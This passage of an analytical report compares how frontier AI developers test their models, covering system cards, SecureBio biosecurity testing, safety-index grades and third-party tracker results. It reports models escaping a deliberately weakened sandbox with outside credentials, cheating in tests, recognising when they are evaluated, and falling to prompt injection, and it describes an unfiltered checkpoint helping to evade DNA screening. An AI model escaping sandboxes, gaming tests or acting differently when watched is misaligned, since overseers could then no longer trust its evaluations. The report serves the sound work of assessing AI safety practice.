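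Much of the disagreement is about government approval, which a law could separate from testing. The law could require an outside test of every model above a certain capability and publication of the main results, but let the developer decide whether to release the model. Officials then couldn't block a launch for political reasons. They also couldn't stop a company from releasing a model despite an alarming result, though the main results would be public.

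## How testing differs between developers

No law covering frontier models prescribes an exact set of tests, so developers still choose most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new flagship model in November 2026, eight days apart, so the two releases are a good pair to compare. The table draws on the companies' own publications, SecureBio's report and reviews of the two system cards. "Not reported" means that these sources don't mention an item, though the company may have done it and the full card may well cover it.

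| | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risks tested | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI research, misalignment |
| Helpful-only version | SecureBio tested one for biology | Not reported |
| Behaviour tests | Hiding obstacles from users, evaluation awareness, evading monitors | Escaping a test environment, impossible tasks, honesty, evasive abilities |
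| Outside evaluators named | SecureBio; others not reported | UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design |
| Thresholds | Critical for hacking, High for the other two risks | Second biology threshold (CB-2) and AI research threshold not reached |
| System card | Published on release day | Published within two days of release |

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are not in this table because the evidence on them below comes from outside assessments, not from their own model cards. Their absence does not mean they tested or published less.

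### OpenAI

OpenAI let SecureBio, an outside organization, test the layers of its biological protections separately, and changed the model because of its findings. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of one checkpoint. One had its biological filters switched off, another also lacked the trained refusals, and others had every protection that customers get. SecureBio asked these versions for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers do. The early version without filters rarely refused, although earlier models tested in the same state had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task.

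The versions with full protections refused throughout, so a test of the finished product would have missed the weakness in the model behind the filters. Someone who got past those filters would have met little resistance. The quality of the repair is harder to judge, because a model can learn to refuse the requests in one test without learning to refuse similar ones. A perfect score on the test that exposed the weakness doesn't rule that out.

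SecureBio also had 15 business days for its work, compared with four for the original Astra. It received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. But the updated configurations arrived only on 6 November, which left at most six business days for the versions closest to release. OpenAI had the final report four days before the launch, and the public got SecureBio's summary 15 days after the launch.

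OpenAI tests for everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. Its card for the original Astra covers health advice, answers to users under 18, images and unintended communication between agents. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated deployment and forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI called these the only statistically significant changes. However, it used a lenient standard, under which about one in ten unchanged categories would show a change by chance, and did not correct for testing many categories, so either change could be noise.

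OpenAI's cards can also change after publication. On 3 August 2026, 25 days after the date on the GPT-5.6 card, the company added results from GPT-Red, a model it trains to invent new attacks on other models. A reader who wants to know what the company knew at launch has to check the change log.

OpenAI reports separately on whether each model in a family reached its risk thresholds. According to passages of the system card quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not, though both reached Critical for hacking. He gave OpenAI credit for admitting the self-improvement result instead of dodging it. OpenAI also reports that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than the old one, which makes the card's behaviour results weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

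### Anthropic

As with version 5.1, Anthropic released version 5.2 as one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, and organisations doing legitimate security or biomedical work can apply for the less restricted Mythos.

Fable is harder to test because other models answer the requests its filters block. Opus 4.8 answers those about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers those about biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. The drop alone doesn't show that they are, since filters block less both when they raise fewer false alarms and when they miss more attacks. A tester would have to count false alarms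 and missed attacks separately, and also attack the older models that answer the blocked requests.

Anthropic tested model behaviour in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, or about four more scenarios than Mythos 5.2, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

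The fall from 21% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance, but better behaviour may not explain all of it. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their conduct in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's other evidence includes monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use and studies of the model's internal activity. OpenAI relies more visibly on replaying real work. The two companies' rates are hard to compare because their tests present different temptations.

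For biology, Anthropic had expert teams attempt difficult projects with help from Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers of little relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were.

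Mythos 5.2 saved experts a lot of time on plans that would probably not work. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it. His complaint is fair, because a grader's estimate nearly doubled from one model to the next, and readers can't tell whether another doubling would change Anthropic's conclusion.

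He disagreed with Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research. METR had just published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the threshold. Eight days after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI declared that its own self-improvement threshold had been reached. The companies define their thresholds differently, so they may not disagree about the facts, but "below the threshold" doesn't mean the same thing in both companies' cards.

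### The other five developers

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded all seven developers from A to F in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The risk assessment grade covers the testing that companies have carried out on their current flagship models. The other grades shown here cover their published promises and how much they share with the public.

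| Developer | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing | Overall | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F | No |

The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before any of the releases in the first table.

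**Google DeepMind** gets the same grade for risk assessment as the two leaders, although the Institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead for its broader tests and varied outside evaluators. Google has extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use. The Institute could not tell which internal body, if any, can stop a release without executives' agreement.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelled as experimental, but did not publish the first model card for it until April. The label made little difference to the risk, since people outside the company were already using the model. A reporting delay like this could now lead to a penalty under California's SB 53. With Gemini 4 Argon in 2026, Google restricted access at first and let the US government test the model early.

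Google's models performed very differently in Gray Swan's public tests. Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection better than any other model covered, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, but the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of tests for cheating, according to iAfrica. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that customers can learn little about a cheaper model from a careful assessment of the flagship.

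**Meta** rose from sixth place to fourth. Its framework now explains in more detail how the company identifies risks and works out how an attack might happen, and its bounties cover flaws related to catastrophic risks. The Institute still wants measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether Meta follows the framework. It also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company. This matters for testing because employees are often the only people who know that a test was rushed or a result left out.

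**xAI** fell from fourth place to seventh. The Institute found "gaping holes" in its evaluations, with no data on whether its models could speed up AI research. xAI has thresholds, but the Institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. xAI also published Grok 4's model card late, in August 2025, after releasing the model in July. Its D for information sharing suggests that transparency remained weak in 2026, though it agreed in May to early government testing. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's tests, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

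**DeepSeek** has no published safety framework. The Institute says DeepSeek defers to government guidance, and calls this "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced systems. Following Chinese regulation may still involve some testing, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what result would have made DeepSeek hold a model back.

**Mistral** came last. It also lacks a full safety framework and did badly on safety benchmarks, which the Institute counts separately from the company's own testing. The Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, which may explain why the company has published so little about them.

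None of the three companies that failed overall answered the survey, where they could have described unpublished tests. Their grades therefore reflect both little testing and little disclosure, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed. Customers choosing a model have good reason to count missing evidence against it.

### When anyone can download the model

DeepSeek and Mistral release the weights of many of their models, as Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have done with some of theirs. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring no longer apply. The model keeps its trained refusals, but a user with modest skill can remove them with further training.

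Which test matters most depends on whether the developer releases the model's weights. Testing a helpful-only version of a closed model shows what could happen if the safeguards failed, whereas for an open-weight model it shows the capabilities some users will have soon after release. It may still underestimate those capabilities, because a determined user can also train the model further on a dangerous task, as OpenAI did in its own tests of gpt-oss. A developer that tested only the version with its refusals intact would learn something about the risk from careless users but almost nothing about the risk from malicious ones.

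A developer can't recall an open-weight model after release. SecureBio found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra while OpenAI still held every copy. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version, but anyone who preferred the faulty one could have kept it. The developer also can't respond when someone later builds a better scaffold or uses more computing power. Tests of an open-weight model have to cover everything people will do with it for years, so it needs a wider margin between its test results and the danger level than a closed model does.

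Developers sometimes argue that an open model adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable one. This is reasonable for a single release. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, small increases in risk can add up, just as they can across one company's minor updates. Comparing each model with a fixed level of dangerous ability, chosen before testing, would avoid this.

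Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be a more promising approach, because users would then have less to uncover. Testers would have to check how much further training it takes to restore the knowledge. If a few days of cheap training are enough, leaving the material out provides very little protection.

Gray Swan found that open-weight models are also generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, even when nobody has tampered with them. The worst on prompt injection was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which attackers compromised 94.3% of the time. If that figure also allows 15 independent attempts, about one attempt in six succeeded, compared with roughly one in 640 for Gemini 4 Argon. Real attempts aren't independent, but the gap is very large either way.

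Some of it may come from protections that a developer runs alongside a closed model rather than the model itself. This distinction hardly matters to a company choosing between a closed and an open model. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, points out that a business hosting an open model itself needs the model to behave reasonably by default, since the business would have to add any other protection. Gray Swan has a potential conflict of interest because it is developing 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's last place suggests that the partnership did not earn it a favorable result.

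Publishing a model's weights helps outside testers. They need no contract or permission to publish their findings, they have white-box access from the start, and they can repeat each other's work. But their testing begins too late to stop the release. A developer could get much of the benefit at less risk by giving selected outsiders the weights a few weeks early, or by first offering the model through its own servers and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming emerges.

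### How much scorecards say about testing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

The scores are low, but the standard was demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice among the 12 on each criterion, which is three times the median.

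Their standard asks each company to name a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and the strength of safeguards it will require if a model shows that sign. Both should follow from a stated limit on how much risk the company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on stating that limit. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for risks that nobody had identified yet, which leaves their testing concentrated on familiar dangers such as biological weapons and hacking.

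Commitments also tended to leave companies free not to act. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several measure risk against what competitors have released, so the companies could all lower their standards together without breaking their commitments. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive in charge of risk.

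These comparisons cover only what the companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not match practice, and they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company that promised thorough tests and then skipped them would therefore score higher than one that ran the tests without promising to. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have since changed.

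A good scorecard can still influence testing. California's fines give a company a reason to keep its framework vague, but public scores give it a reason to be specific. If the company does make specific commitments, a regulator can enforce them.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers testing more directly. Its risk assessment area covers which dangerous abilities a company tested for, how hard it tried to draw them out, whether it ran trials with human participants, and whether outsiders tested the models or reviewed the results. But this area has only 6 of the index's 37 indicators, and many of the rest concern governance, public policy, military work or plans for the distant future. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely particular models perform.

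The index also goes out of date quickly. In July, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before deploying a model widely inside the company. By September, OpenAI had introduced a test that could block wide internal use of Astra. The recommendation was sound, but OpenAI's grade that autumn was still based on its earlier practice.

Gray Swan's tracker tests models rather than developers' promises, and its rankings differ from the Institute's index. Google is third in the index, but its models ranked first on prompt injection and did very badly on cheating. The tracker can't show whether a developer tested its model properly before release, since a careless developer may get lucky and release a well-behaved model. A buyer considering a particular model would learn most from the tracker. Judging how a developer will handle its next model requires reading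 its system cards over several releases and checking what it did when a test went badly.
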